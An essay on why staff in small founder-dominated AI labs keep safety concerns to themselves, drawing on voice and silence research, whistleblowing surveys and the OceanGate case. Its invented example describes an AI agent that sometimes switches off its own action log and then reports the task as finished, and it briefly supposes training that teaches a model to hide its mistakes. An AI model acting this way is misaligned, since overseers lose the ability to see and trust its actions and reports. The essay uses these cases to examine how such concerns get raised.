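# Why safety concerns go unvoiced in small founder-dominated AI organizations

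## What silence means, and what is known about it in small AI labs

Management researchers and organizational psychologists have long studied employee silence. People often notice a problem at work and could describe it, but keep it to themselves. This silence matters in companies that build AI because many faults of an AI system are visible first, and sometimes only, to the people who train and test it. In young AI organizations, one or two founders may control the research plan, the payroll, the shares and the board, so the only person who could act on a concern is often the one whose decision it questions.

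### The path of a concern

In a hypothetical case, a lab of 15 people is a week away from launching an AI agent that handles customers' email and files, and the founder has promised investors the date. A junior researcher runs a last batch of tests and finds that in 6 of 200 runs, the model switched off the log that records its actions, then reported the task as finished. The cause could be a bug in the test software, or the model could be evading oversight that gets in its way. Finding out would take about two weeks.

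For those six runs to affect the launch, five things have to happen in order.

1. The researcher has to notice them. A glance at the average score would have missed them, and so would a colleague who never sees the raw logs because the lab keeps projects secret from one another. A group convinced that it is the careful one in the industry can also learn to file odd results under noise.
2. She has to judge the result worth raising. The founder wrote papers that she studied as a student, and she may conclude that she has misunderstood something. Two colleagues saw the same output and said nothing. She takes that as reassurance, while they may be taking the same reassurance from her.
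3. She has to speak. At this point the price comes into view: shares she has not yet earned, a reference from a founder whom every other employer in the field knows, the founder's temper the last time someone questioned a date. An anonymous note would not help, because only one person runs those tests.
4. Someone with power has to hear her. Her lab has no independent director and no safety committee, so that someone is the founder, who may hear nerves or a complaint about the schedule instead of a finding about the model.
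5. Someone has to act. A founder who understands the result perfectly well can still launch, and nobody inside can overrule the decision. The other 14 people will also watch what happens to her, and draw their conclusions about the next worry.

The more steps a concern has to pass through, the less likely it is to get through. If each of the five steps went right 80% of the time, independently of the others, about one concern in three would get through (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). In practice, the steps are not independent. A researcher who expects the founder to brush her off at step four will probably stop at step three, or talk herself out of the worry at step two. Silence is hard to study largely because a concern dropped at any of the first three steps usually leaves no trace.

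### Voice, silence and whistleblowing

Voice means choosing to tell someone with the power to act about a problem, doubt or suggestion. If the researcher only grumbles to a friend at the next desk, that does not count. Silence means withholding a concern one actually has. If she sincerely concludes that the test software is broken, she has no concern to withhold and is not silent in this sense, though the founder would notice no difference.

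Psychological safety is the shared belief in a team that members will not be punished or humiliated for speaking up. Amy Edmondson, who introduced the idea to the study of work teams in 1999, treated it as a property of the team rather than of individual temperament. It covers only fear, which is one of the two usual reasons for keeping quiet. Members of a team that feels safe may still say little because they think nothing they say will change the plan.

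Whistleblowing is narrower than voice. It means reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger, through a formal channel or outside the organization, to someone who may be able to stop it. Karl Koch founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies. In *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he says a report can go to someone inside the company, to a regulator, or to the public. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, had taken the first route. He worked on OpenAI's "red team" for GPT-4, the group of testers who probe a model for faults before release, and thought the effort was too small and the safety measures ineffective. He took this to OpenAI's board and, by his account, lost his place in the program for it. OpenAI was no longer a small lab by then, but his concern followed a recognizable sequence,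 passing the first three steps and running into trouble after that.

Most whistleblowers seem to report outside their organization only after raising the concern internally has failed. AIWI's *AI Companies*, a campaign page that urges AI developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, cites a 2021 report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays rewards for tips about financial misconduct. Three-quarters of the people who received a reward had first tried to fix the problem inside their firms. That figure comes from finance and covers only people who eventually reported, so it excludes those who tried once internally and gave up, or never tried.

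### Leaving, objecting or waiting

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described how members of an organization that is getting worse can leave (exit) or object (voice). Loyalty delays exit long enough to make voice worth trying. A believable threat to leave gives an objection weight, but when leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality tend to leave first, so the organization loses its best critics.

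In the invented lab, exit would be a poor signal. If the researcher resigns with a polite note about new challenges, the founder loses the only person who runs those tests and learns nothing about the six runs. Loyalty might lead her to stay and argue, or to wait quietly, trusting that the founder has thought of everything. Hirschman recognized this quiet waiting among loyal members but gave it no separate name, and here it counts as silence.

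### How a whole organization goes quiet

Hirschman's scheme explains the choice each person makes, but not why nearly everyone in some organizations makes the same one. Morrison and Milliken (2000), two management scholars at New York University, took up that question in *Organizational silence*. They used the title phrase for withholding that is widespread in an organization, not confined to a few individuals. Their answer is a theoretical model built on earlier research, and their shorter account, *Sounds of Silence*, sets out the chain of causes plainly.

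Silence starts with managers, who, like most people, dislike criticism and find it less credible and more threatening when it comes from subordinates. Many also believe, though they rarely say so, that employees are out for themselves, that management knows best, and that agreement is a sign of health. Such managers have little reason to invite dissent, so they keep decisions among a few people and provide few ways for employees to raise concerns. Day to day, they attribute objections to self-interest or confusion, show annoyance at whoever raised them, and ask for feedback mainly from people who are likely to agree.

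Employees then share what they have seen and heard, which turns private caution into organizational silence. Their information is incomplete, and much of it is second-hand. In one of Morrison and Milliken's examples, someone voices dissent and soon afterwards misses an expected promotion. Coworkers link the two events, whether or not one caused the other, and soon take it as fact that dissenters get punished. Employees come to agree that speaking up is dangerous, useless, or both. Management hears no objections and mistakes the quiet for consensus. Employees who feel shut out become less committed, which seems to confirm management's existing low opinion of them.

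Morrison and Milliken's model only partly fits a 15-person lab. They expected tall hierarchies to make silence worse, because top managers rarely meet the people at the bottom and so rarely trust them. A tiny lab has hardly any hierarchy, and the founder may sit three desks away, which should help. But the model also links silence to centralized decisions, and decisions in such a lab are about as centralized as they can be. Morrison and Milliken also expected shared perceptions to form most readily where people resemble one another, stay for a long time and depend on each other's work, and a close founding team often meets all three conditions. A small lab may therefore be slower to fall silent because of distance between staff and the founder, but quicker to do so after one bad episode, because everyone will soon hear about it. The model gives no way to tell which effect is larger.

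The supporting numbers come from ordinary workplaces. In an *Industry Week* survey of 845 line managers, only 29 percent of first-level supervisors thought their organization encouraged people to express opinions openly. Morrison and Milliken interviewed working MBA students and found that 85 percent had at some point felt unable to raise a concern.

### Recognizing founder dominance

Founder dominance is a situation in which one or a few founders control votes, hiring, pay and technical direction, with no one inside able to overrule them. An outsider can look for five marks:

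- voting control, through a majority of shares, a special class of shares or other people's proxies
- the power to fill or outvote the board
- the final word on hiring and firing
- technical prestige, so great that staff treat the founder's judgment as settling a research question
- control of funding, because the money is the founder's own or comes from investors who are backing the founder personally

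The first two are recorded in legal documents, which private companies seldom publish. Prestige, which is a matter of opinion, is perhaps the most important mark in a research lab.

Several AI organizations showed some of these marks early on. According to OpenAI's 2024 account of its years as a small nonprofit, its co-founder and leading funder, Elon Musk, asked in 2017 for majority equity, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive in a planned for-profit arm, and withheld money during the talks. Another donor covered salaries. Musk did not get that control and left the board in 2018, so the episode shows the leverage of funding more than complete dominance. Former OpenAI executive Mira Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025, and press reports that year said her board voting rights let her outvote all the other directors combined. Safe Superintelligence had about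 ten employees when it raised $1 billion in 2024, largely on the scientific reputation of its co-founder Ilya Sutskever. These cases show that the structure exists at about the size of the invented lab, but they are not evidence that anyone at these organizations kept a concern back.

### What surveys and cases cover

No published study appears to have measured silence inside AI labs this small. The closest attempt was a four-minute survey posted in April 2026 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site that many AI safety researchers read. *“Prestige Tax”* (James-Hartree, 2026) asked interns, junior researchers and others with under five years' experience at AI safety organizations what they withheld, why, and how much this held back the work. The organizations it named, including METR, Apollo and Redwood, mostly test AI systems or do safety research. They are small enough to be relevant,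 but they lack a startup's product launches and investor deadlines. The post had no results as of September 2026. Any results would tend to overrepresent people who already have something to say about silence, because the survey recruits through a post on that subject.

AIWI and Coventry University have run a more careful survey. It has ethics approval, does not track respondents' internet addresses, and asks what stops people from speaking up and how companies weigh their concerns. It is open only to staff of six large developers: Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. In June 2026 a report was still forthcoming, according to the survey's page, and no findings seem to have been published since.

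On The Cognitive Revolution, Koch described partial results from what looks like an earlier AIWI survey, also of staff at leading labs. Responses were still coming in. About half of the respondents had little confidence in their ability to judge a risk, which is the second step of the path. About 55 percent worked at companies that claim to have a whistleblowing policy but did not know it existed. None were confident that a government would understand a report or act on it. That unanimity suggests a small sample, and AIWI recruited many respondents through its own network, so the percentages deserve less weight than the respondents' comments. One found it "uncomfortable to inquire" about the procedures. Another, quoted by AIWI, expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation".

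*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported a much larger figure, which circulated in October 2026. In a survey by a firm called Movchan Agency, 82 percent of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. When asked why, 42 percent named fear of an industry blacklist and 40 percent named fear of losing equity. The 82 percent figure is weaker evidence of silence about safety than it looks, because the question covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy. A person who kept quiet about a doubt over a marketing claim counts the same as one who hid a dangerous test result. "AI worker" is also a loose category that could include people far from any research lab.

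Some AI employees do voice their concerns. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs, including senior researchers, signed a letter of concern about AI, according to Fortune (2026). But signing a letter with that many people is different from objecting in a room of 15, where the founder immediately knows who is speaking.

Collections of cases have the opposite defect to surveys because they include only people who did speak. AIWI and the group Blueprint for Free Speech have documented 22 whistleblower cases at seven AI and technology companies. The 16 anonymous cases come from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers a wider set of cases from 15 industries, but they run from 1978 to 2020, so they predate nearly all of today's small labs.

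Collecting better evidence will be awkward. At a lab of 15, a respondent's job title and years of service are enough to identify the person, so an honest promise of anonymity would mean asking for almost no detail, or pooling many labs until the differences between them disappear. Companies may resist as well. One AI company answered an AIWI campaign on whistleblowing with a cease-and-desist letter, as AIWI told Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*

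## How an employee decides whether to speak

At the third step of the path, the researcher with the six odd runs either goes to the founder or doesn't. Much of the research on voice treats this moment as a weighing of two beliefs: that speaking may change something, and that it may bring punishment. On this account she speaks if

*p* × *V* > *q* × *C*

Here *p* is the chance that speaking changes the decision, *V* is how much she values that change, *q* is the chance of punishment, and *C* is how much the punishment would harm her. She decides using her own estimates of all four, so expecting the founder to react furiously can keep her silent even if the founder would in fact have thanked her.

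She may stay silent for two reasons. If *p* is close to zero, speaking seems futile, and no promise of protection will change her mind. If *q* × *C* is large, she keeps quiet out of fear, even though she thinks the founder might well listen.

### A worked example

Suppose the researcher would give up $50,000 of her own money to have the launch wait two weeks while someone investigates the six runs. She puts her chance of persuading the founder at 20 percent. She also sees a 15 percent chance that the founder will hold the objection against her, which she expects would cost her $200,000 in lost shares, a weaker reference and months of looking for work. (All these numbers are invented.)

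- For speaking: 0.20 × $50,000 = $10,000
- Against speaking: 0.15 × $200,000 = $30,000

She stays quiet, and given her estimates she has made no mistake.

The lab, by contrast, would gain if she spoke up. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the six runs come from a real fault, that such a fault would cost the lab $20 million after launch, and that a two-week delay, costing $300,000, would be enough to find and fix it. Waiting is then worth 0.10 × $20 million − $300,000 = $1.7 million to the lab. Since she has only a one-in-five chance of persuading the founder, her speaking up is worth a fifth of that, or $340,000. Her silence saves her an expected $20,000 and costs the lab 17 times as much. Neither calculation includes harm to customers that the lab never pays for.

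The two sums differ because she would bear all of the punishment but receive very little of the benefit. If she owned half a percent of the company, her share of the $1.7 million would be $8,500, and the other $41,500 of her $50,000 would come from conscience.

With the other numbers fixed, she would speak if her chance of persuading the founder rose above 60 percent or her chance of being punished fell below 5 percent. A founder could try to change either, but first has to know which one is keeping her quiet.

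### What 40 employees kept to themselves

The best-known evidence on why employees stay silent comes from *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003). The researchers recruited 40 full-time employees from four part-time MBA classes at a large urban university and interviewed each for 25 to 45 minutes. They worked in consulting, finance, new media, pharmaceuticals, advertising and other industries, and had spent an average of four years in their current jobs. Thirty-four of the 40, the 85 percent cited in the previous section, said they had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they thought was important with their bosses. About half said they were generally comfortable speaking up, 23 percent said they were not comfortable at all, and the rest could speak only to some people or about some subjects.

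Most interviewees gave more than one reason for keeping quiet, so the shares add up to more than 100 percent.

| Reason given | Share of the 40 interviewees |
|---|---|
| Own inexperience, short tenure or low rank | 32.5% |
| Fear of a negative label, such as "troublemaker" | 30% |
| Hierarchical or unsupportive organization | 30% |
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 27.5% |
| Futility | 25% |
| Fear of retaliation or punishment | 22.5% |
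| Worry about harming or embarrassing someone else | 20% |
| Distant or unsupportive supervisor | 20% |

In this study, 85 percent of employees said they had felt unable to raise something at least once. This does not mean that 85 percent withhold important information out of fear. Fear was not the only reason people gave. Nine of the 40 named retaliation, and ten named futility. The table lists three kinds of fear, but their counts can't be added to get a total because the same person could name all three. Depending on the overlap, anywhere from 12 to 32 people mentioned at least one.

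"Important information" also overstates much of what they withheld, since the 85 percent includes anyone who once held back a complaint about their salary. The most common subject was the competence or performance of a colleague or boss (37.5 percent), followed by problems with how the organization worked (35 percent) and pay (27.5 percent). Only 20 percent mentioned an ethical or fairness issue.

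The participants were 40 volunteers from business school classes, most of them fairly young, who knew the study was about speaking to superiors. Even with a random sample of 40, chance alone would leave a range of roughly 71 to 93 percent. The study is much better evidence of what people think about when deciding whether to speak than of how common silence is.

Milliken and colleagues noticed that interviewees feared the consequences of a label more than the label itself. In a second model, which they call speculative, a "troublemaker" loses trust and credibility, is then left out of discussions, struggles to get the cooperation the job requires, and ends up doing the job worse. One woman in financial services said that after such a label "it's very, very difficult to get any work done". On this view, *C* in the inequality can be large even where nobody gets fired. A researcher in a 15-person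 lab who needs colleagues to review her code and share computing time has few other people to turn to if those relationships sour.

The model also assumes that employees estimate *q* calmly, which they often don't. Milliken and colleagues cite research showing that frightened people more easily recall information that fits their fear, and so tend to overestimate the danger. Other employees had based their estimate on a colleague's experience. One interviewee knew that a coworker had raised the same matter and been told, in effect, to expect nothing more, so she concluded that speaking up would gain her nothing and make her look bad.

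### Rules that replace the weighing

Employees often decide whether to speak without weighing the risks and benefits. Detert and Edmondson (2011) argue in *Implicit Voice Theories* that people hold taken-for-granted beliefs about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate, and follow them without checking whether they fit the situation. The work began with interviews at a large high-tech multinational, where the two researchers talked to more than 230 employees from every level (Edmondson, *The importance of psychological safety*, HR Magazine). These employees were withholding ideas for improvement as well as bad news, which is hard to explain by a realistic estimate of the risk.

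The two researchers used a survey to check whether the beliefs existed more widely, then developed questionnaire measures for five of them in two further studies:

- The boss feels ownership of the way things are done, and will take criticism of it personally.
- Don't raise a problem without solid data or a solution.
- Don't go over the boss's head.
- Don't embarrass the boss in front of others.
- Speaking up is bad for your career.

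The measures helped predict silence even after Detert and Edmondson accounted for more familiar causes. A person following one of these rules may not feel afraid. Detert and Edmondson, in a passage quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, describe the reluctance as sometimes "a sense of inappropriateness" rather than intense fear. The researcher in the invented lab might never consider whether this particular founder would mind hearing about the six runs at the Monday meeting, because raising them there would just seem wrong.

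Detert and Edmondson suggested that people learn such rules early, from parents, teachers and coaches. If so, a new employee may arrive at a lab already obeying rules that its founder never made and doesn't know about. But the workplace seems to matter too. In *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate*, Knoll, Neves and colleagues surveyed 696 employees in 129 teams at 67 Portuguese organizations. Differences between teams accounted for about 23 percent of the variation in how strongly people held the rules, so teammates resembled one another more than chance would explain. Teams may teach the rules, people who hold them may choose similar teams, or those who don't hold them may leave. A survey taken at one point in time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

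Knoll and colleagues also asked people why they had kept quiet over the previous six weeks. People in teams that saw their manager as open to hearing problems reported less silence out of both resignation and fear, but the link was stronger for resignation (a coefficient of −0.75) than for fear (−0.49). An open manager may do more to persuade people that speaking up is worthwhile than that it is safe.

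### Fear and futility

Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021), in *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, tested the two beliefs against each other. Their meta-analysis of 162 papers included data on voice from more than 50,000 people and data on silence from about 12,500. They then looked for the same pattern in a six-month study that surveyed employees repeatedly.

Their first result was that voice and silence had a correlation of only −0.15 across people, where −1 would make them exact opposites. A person either raises a single issue or doesn't, but over many issues the same person can speak up often and also stay silent often. The invented researcher might argue with the founder every week about computing budgets and data quality, and still say nothing about the one result that threatens the launch.

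The two beliefs also mattered to different degrees. Perceived impact, the belief that one can influence what happens at work, corresponds roughly to *p*. Psychological safety corresponds to a low *q* × *C*. Sherf and colleagues calculated how much each contributed to the variation that their statistical model could explain:

| | Perceived impact | Psychological safety |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | 67% | 28% |
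| Silence | 11% | 85% |

These are shares of the explained variation only, so the 67 percent for perceived impact is not its share of all the differences in how much people speak.

Sherf and colleagues propose that voice belongs to the part of human motivation that pursues rewards, and silence to the part that avoids threats. Whether or not that is right, the pattern limits the use of the inequality, which describes one decision about one concern reasonably well but is a poor guide to how much a person speaks up overall. In the inequality, a lower risk of punishment can always make up for a low chance of success, as long as that chance is above zero. Over months of work, the two seem less interchangeable.

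If a lab's founder is kind but never changes a plan, staff may hide little but also volunteer little. A founder who acts on good ideas but punishes unwelcome ones may hear plenty of suggestions and never learn which worries people left out. The second case is more dangerous because the founder can mistake a steady flow of ideas for candour.

Fear may matter more for safety concerns than the 28 percent in the table suggests. Morrison's 2014 review, *Employee Voice and Silence*, notes a finding that psychological safety is more closely associated with pointing out problems than with making suggestions, and a safety concern is almost by definition a problem. But a 33-country study found no link between fear-based silence and power distance, the extent to which people accept that power is unequal and that subordinates should not contradict superiors. Greater power distance was associated with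 more resigned silence and more silence meant to protect others. Deference to a founder could therefore keep people quiet without frightening them. This extrapolates from national cultures to a single workplace, and nobody seems to have tested it in an AI lab.

Sherf and colleagues also found that silence accounted for 92 percent of the explained variation in burnout, and voice for 8 percent. The inequality does not include burnout. If withholding a worry wears people down, that harm should count in favor of speaking, and an employee who ignores it will keep quiet more often than is good for her.

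### When proof is the price of a hearing

Of the five unspoken rules, the demand for solid data probably does the most to keep employees from raising concerns about AI safety. It is also the easiest to defend, because research labs rely on evidence and a founder who says "show me the data" is asking for what a good scientist should bring.

Many of these concerns are about rare events, which are hard to catch in testing. Suppose an agent switches off its log once in every 1,000 runs. A batch of 200 test runs has about an 18 percent chance (1 − 0.999^200) of catching this at least once, so the tester will usually have no evidence to show. She would need about 3,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing the fault. If customers then give the agent 10,000 tasks a day, it will switch off its log about ten times a day.

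In the invented case, the researcher at least has six examples. They are good evidence that something happened but weak evidence of why, and finding out why would take the two weeks she is asking for. If the founder wants proof before granting the time, she can't take the concern further on work time. She could try to gather the evidence quietly in the evenings, but the launch is a week away.

Other concerns are about systems that do not exist yet. A researcher may suspect that a training method which works on the current model will teach a more capable one to hide its mistakes. She can offer an argument, and perhaps an analogy with a smaller experiment, but she cannot measure the future model. An organization that requires strict proof will reject her concern until someone has built the system, whether or not she is right.

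The rule affects both sides of the inequality. An employee without proof expects the founder to dismiss her, which lowers *p*, and expects colleagues to think her an alarmist, which raises *q*. The rule most affects people who doubt their own judgment, as about half of the respondents in AIWI's partial survey did. According to Edmondson's account in HR Magazine, Enno Siemsen and colleagues found in a study of several US manufacturing and service companies that psychological safety helped people speak up even when they lacked confidence. That is encouraging for uncertain concerns, but a factory worker can usually check a suspected fault by inspecting the machine, and an AI safety concern may be harder to check.

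The founder can reasonably reply that a lab cannot act on every unsupported worry. If a team of 15 raises 50 worries a year and each one stops work for two weeks, the stoppages add up to 100 weeks, nearly twice the length of the year. Most of the worries will turn out to be nothing, and staff who see launches stopped for nothing will start to discount later alarms, including real ones. An objection without evidence can also hide a dislike of the project or its leader. Requiring evidence protects the lab's time and keeps colleagues' work from being halted on a hunch.

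This reply is right about stopping work, but it doesn't justify refusing to listen. Hearing each of the 50 worries for half an hour would take the founder 25 hours a year. The evidence needed to stop work should then depend on the stakes. In the worked example, a delay costing $300,000 could prevent a loss of $20 million, so it is worth it once the chance of a real fault exceeds 1.5 percent, which is far short of proof. If the possible loss were only $2 million, the threshold would be 15 percent, and the founder would be right to launch despite a 10 percent chance of a fault.

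The founder can accept every step of the arithmetic and still put the chance of a fault at one in a thousand. But the founder and the employee would then be disagreeing about a number, which a few more tests might change. If employees needed proof before raising a worry, that conversation would never start. However, if the founder listens politely to all 50 worries and acts on none of them, staff will soon learn that raising worries in the half hour is futile, and they will stop.

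### What these studies cannot show

Almost everything known about this decision comes from self-reports. These are especially limited for unspoken rules, since a person who follows a rule automatically may not notice its influence. Reported motives are also unreliable. Questionnaires ask, for instance, how often someone has kept quiet because of fear of retaliation. *An integrative systematic review of employee silence and voice in healthcare* points out that there is no way to tell whether the answer reflects a recent bad experience or a general belief that speaking up is unwelcome. In either case, the answer doesn't measure how dangerous it actually is to speak up.

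Most of the evidence on why employees speak up or stay silent is correlational. People who feel influential speak more, but speaking up and getting results may also make people feel influential. Sherf and colleagues tested for this in their six-month study and found that voice and silence did not predict later perceived impact or psychological safety. That makes the reverse explanation less likely, but a third factor, such as a change of manager, could still explain the correlations. Experiments can test causes more directly. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don’t Speak Up* describes three studies by Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan, one of them a laboratory experiment, that identified a feeling of powerlessness as a root cause of silence. But laboratory experiments are less realistic because they cannot put a participant's career and shares at stake.

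Measures of how often employees speak up don't capture what they speak up about. On most scales, someone who makes ten suggestions about meeting schedules but withholds one dangerous test result will appear to speak up often and withhold little. Morrison (2023), in *Employee Voice and Silence*, reviewed 158 papers published between 2014 and 2021 and found a related gap in the standard scales, which don't cover raising misconduct, harassment or fraud. Researchers have mostly studied voice that helps the organization, and Morrison considers ethical voice the field's most significant blind spot. This research could easily miss a safety concern that would delay a lab's launch, because raising it may be good for the public but bad for the company, at least in the short term.

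Morrison's definition of voice also leaves out talk among colleagues and reports to outsiders, so the studies show little about whom, if anyone, an employee tells after deciding not to tell the boss. She writes that it is "unclear how to best advise organizational leaders" because the findings about leadership are so numerous and inconsistent.

None of these studies sampled a small AI lab, and little research covers even ordinary software teams. In *A Perspective on the Role of Human Behaviors in Software Development*, Sánchez-Gordón, Akbar and colleagues (2023) outlined a test of Sherf and colleagues' theory on such teams and found only a few earlier studies to build on. In one of these, an experiment about a distributed software project, some of the usual causes of silence did not seem to apply.

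## How a dominant founder discourages challenge

The researcher in the invented lab estimates *p* and *q* mostly by watching the founder. A founder can lower the first estimate and raise the second without threatening anyone, just by running meetings the way powerful people tend to.

### From feeling powerful to deciding badly

Suppose the lab holds a half-hour meeting on the Monday before the launch. The founder, who has just closed a funding round and feels in command, talks for 20 minutes, which leaves the other 14 people about 43 seconds each. The founder then asks whether anyone sees a problem, while already closing the laptop. The staff infer that the decision is final and the question is a courtesy, so the researcher doesn't mention the six odd runs in which the agent switched off its own log. An engineer knows that the launch version gives the agent administrator rights it never had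 in testing, but he doesn't mention this either because it looks like a routine change. Either fact alone might not stop a launch. Nobody in the room knows both, so nobody sees that an agent that sometimes switches off its own log is about to get much wider powers, and the founder goes ahead with the launch.

Psychologists call this a hidden profile, a problem where the facts are spread among a group's members and none of them can find the right answer from their own share. Staff can stay quiet here without being afraid, because the founder's talking has mainly lowered *p*, their sense that anything they add could matter.

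Tost, Gino and Larrick (2013), in *When Power Makes Others Speechless*, tested the whole sequence in three experiments on leader power. Their results call for caution because Harvard revoked Francesca Gino's tenure in 2025 after finding that she had committed research misconduct, which she denies. Amabile and Kaplan (2022), in *Report of Inquiry Committee Concerning Allegations against Dr. Francesca Gino*, examined four allegations, all about other papers. But Many Co-Authors, a site where Gino's collaborators reported who had handled the data for each joint paper, lists her as involved in collecting the data for all three experiments. The site's organizers did not vet those answers, and nobody appears to have published an independent check of the 2013 paper's data.

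The first experiment put 106 students into 20 teams for a simulated climb of Everest that lasted about 80 minutes. Each member had different information about weather, health or supplies. The day before, half the leaders wrote a few sentences about a time they had held power over someone and how that experience could guide them in the exercise. The other leaders wrote nothing. Teams whose leaders had written about power met 59 percent of their goals, compared with 76 percent for the other teams. Teammates estimated that the leaders who had written about power talked for 33 percent of the time and the other leaders for 19 percent. An equal share would have been about 20 percent. Teammates also rated the leaders who had written about power as less open to ideas.

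In the second experiment, 48 teams of three tried to solve a murder from clues divided among them. When the person wearing a "LEADER" name tag had been primed to feel powerful, 3 of 12 teams named the right suspect, compared with 9 of 12 when the leader had not been primed. Without the tag, priming made no clear difference. Tost and colleagues concluded that a feeling of power makes people domineering, but that others give way only to someone with a formal title. The primed leaders scored only 1.7 out of 7 on a scale of autocratic behavior, and their teams rated their own communication at 5.7 out of 7. A team could therefore lose most of the benefit of talking and still believe it had talked quite freely.

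The third experiment tested whether it helped to tell leaders that every member had something unique to contribute. Thirty-eight teams of four chose among candidates for a finance job, and they could identify the best one only by pooling what they knew. Without the added instruction, none of the nine teams with a primed leader chose the best candidate, compared with five of the nine with an unprimed leader. With the instruction, the gap disappeared, though the statistical support for this remedy is weak (*p* = .08).

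These results would call for caution even without the doubts about Gino's other work. The difference in talking time in the Everest experiment was nearly three standard deviations, which is enormous for a few sentences written the day before. The primed leaders had also been told to apply their memory of power to the team, so they may simply have been following instructions. The reliability statistics for the communication scale are identical in the second and third experiments, even though the participants were different. A copying error would explain this, but only the raw data could show whether there was one.

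The case against dominant leaders does not depend on this paper. Tost and colleagues cite two studies that did not involve Gino. In a 2011 study by Kelly See, Elizabeth Morrison and others, power made people less likely to listen. In Amy Edmondson's 2003 field study of operating-room teams, larger power differences were associated with less team learning. A related paper on why the powerful ignore advice, by the same three authors as the Everest study, cannot serve as independent support because Many Co-Authors lists Gino as involved in collecting all of its data too. There is fair evidence that power reduces listening and that steep hierarchies are associated with poorer learning, but much weaker evidence for the full sequence of steps connecting these findings.

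### Founders who feel out of their depth

A leader can also shut out input because of insecurity. *Managing to Stay in the Dark* (Fast, Burris and Bartel, 2014) reports a field study in which managers who doubted they could meet the demands of their role asked for less input than other managers did, and their employees spoke up less. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers made some participants feel less capable as managers. Those participants asked for less input, were harsher in judging an employee who spoke up, and made less use of the employee's suggestions. Defensiveness accounted for the effect.

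The study covered managers rather than founders, but a founder could easily meet both conditions. A gifted researcher who has never managed anyone may control every vote in the company and still feel like an impostor when someone asks about the launch plan. Confident and insecure founders look much the same to others, since both talk a lot and ask little, but they may need different treatment. A reminder that the staff know things the founder doesn't might help a confident founder but make an insecure one more defensive.

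### Countries, people and teams

The term "power distance," meaning people's acceptance of unequal power, refers to three different things, and evidence about one is often weak evidence about the others.

A national power distance score averages many people's answers or values into a single figure. Anicich, Swaab and Galinsky (2015), in *Hierarchical cultural values predict success and fatality in high-stakes teams*, used a measure of this kind to study 30,625 Himalayan climbers from 56 countries on 5,104 expeditions. More climbers reached the summit, and more died, on expeditions from countries with more hierarchical values.

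The pattern appeared only in group expeditions, not in solo climbs, where nobody can defer to a leader or keep quiet in front of one. It also held after controls for risk preferences, conditions on the mountain and other features of the countries. This suggests that the cause lies in something happening within groups, rather than in climbers from those countries taking more risks. The expedition records can't identify the cause, since they don't record who had doubts and kept them quiet. In a separate part of the study, which measured expectations rather than observing teams, expert climbers from 27 countries expected a hierarchical team to coordinate better but to share less information and feel less safe speaking up.

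The second meaning is a personal belief about how much deference a boss is owed. Two colleagues from the same country can differ widely on this, so a national average is a poor predictor of how a particular researcher will behave. A lab that hires from a dozen countries will also have a mixture of beliefs.

The third is a feature of one team and is more exactly called an authority gradient. This is the difference in standing between two people working together, and it affects how readily the junior one challenges the senior one. The idea comes from aviation, where airlines later trained crews to deal with it. The gradient between a founder and a new hire can be very steep even in a lab where everyone uses first names and claims to dislike hierarchy, because it comes from the founder's votes, control of payroll and scientific reputation.

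| Level | What researchers look at | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Country | Average values in a population | Hierarchical values go with more summits and more deaths in group climbs (Anicich and colleagues) |
| Person | An individual's own beliefs about bosses | Rules such as "don't embarrass the boss" help predict silence (Detert and Edmondson) |
| Team | Titles, standing and behavior in one group | Larger power differences go with less learning (Edmondson's operating rooms) |

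The last row matters most for a 15-person lab. The Himalayan study has by far the largest sample, but its measure is the least related to how a founder and a researcher interact.

### OceanGate

OceanGate, a submersible company in Everett, Washington, is probably the best-investigated case of a small firm whose founder could overrule everyone. Its carbon-fiber submersible, Titan, imploded on a dive to the wreck of the Titanic on June 18, 2023. All five people aboard died, including Stockton Rush, the company's co-founder and chief executive. The US Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) is more than 300 pages long and draws on testimony from 26 witnesses over nine days of public hearings.

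Rush was chief executive, board secretary, chief pilot and main investor. Aerossurance's *OceanGate Titan* reproduces the report's section on safety culture, which describes board meetings where he announced plans and the directors commented on them. One director, a retired Coast Guard admiral appointed to help with regulatory compliance, told investigators that he had no background in marine safety when he joined.

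David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, repeatedly asked to see documents on the strength of the first Titan hull, then inspected the vessel and wrote a critical report. At a meeting on January 19, 2018, which OceanGate recorded, Rush acknowledged that Lochridge's attention to safety had been the main reason for hiring him. But Rush said Lochridge's idea of the correct approach was now "fundamentally opposite" to his own, and added that he would not force anyone to join his "religion". OceanGate fired Lochridge shortly afterwards.

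Lochridge's concern got through the first four steps of the five-step path. He had even met the unspoken demand for solid evidence with a written inspection. The concern failed at the fifth step because the man who heard it disagreed and nobody could overrule him.

#### The staff who remained

The US Coast Guard concluded that the dismissal signaled to the remaining senior staff that they should keep opposing views to themselves. Employees feared that becoming known as difficult would hurt their careers at OceanGate and in the wider submersible industry. Milliken and colleagues' interviewees had likewise worried about being labeled "troublemakers", and the submersible industry was small enough for that label to follow a person from one employer to the next.

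Some people still objected, and at least once it worked. In the spring of 2019, the director of engineering told Rush that the hull was flexing too much and refused to approve that year's Titanic expedition. Rush scheduled more test dives instead. In May, a pilot inspecting the vessel before a dive found a crack behind the inner lining and raised the alarm at once. The crack was about four feet long. According to a former director, Rush wanted to grind it out and dive again within three weeks, but OceanGate eventually scrapped the hull. The company blamed the postponed expedition on its support ship and did not tell customers about the crack.

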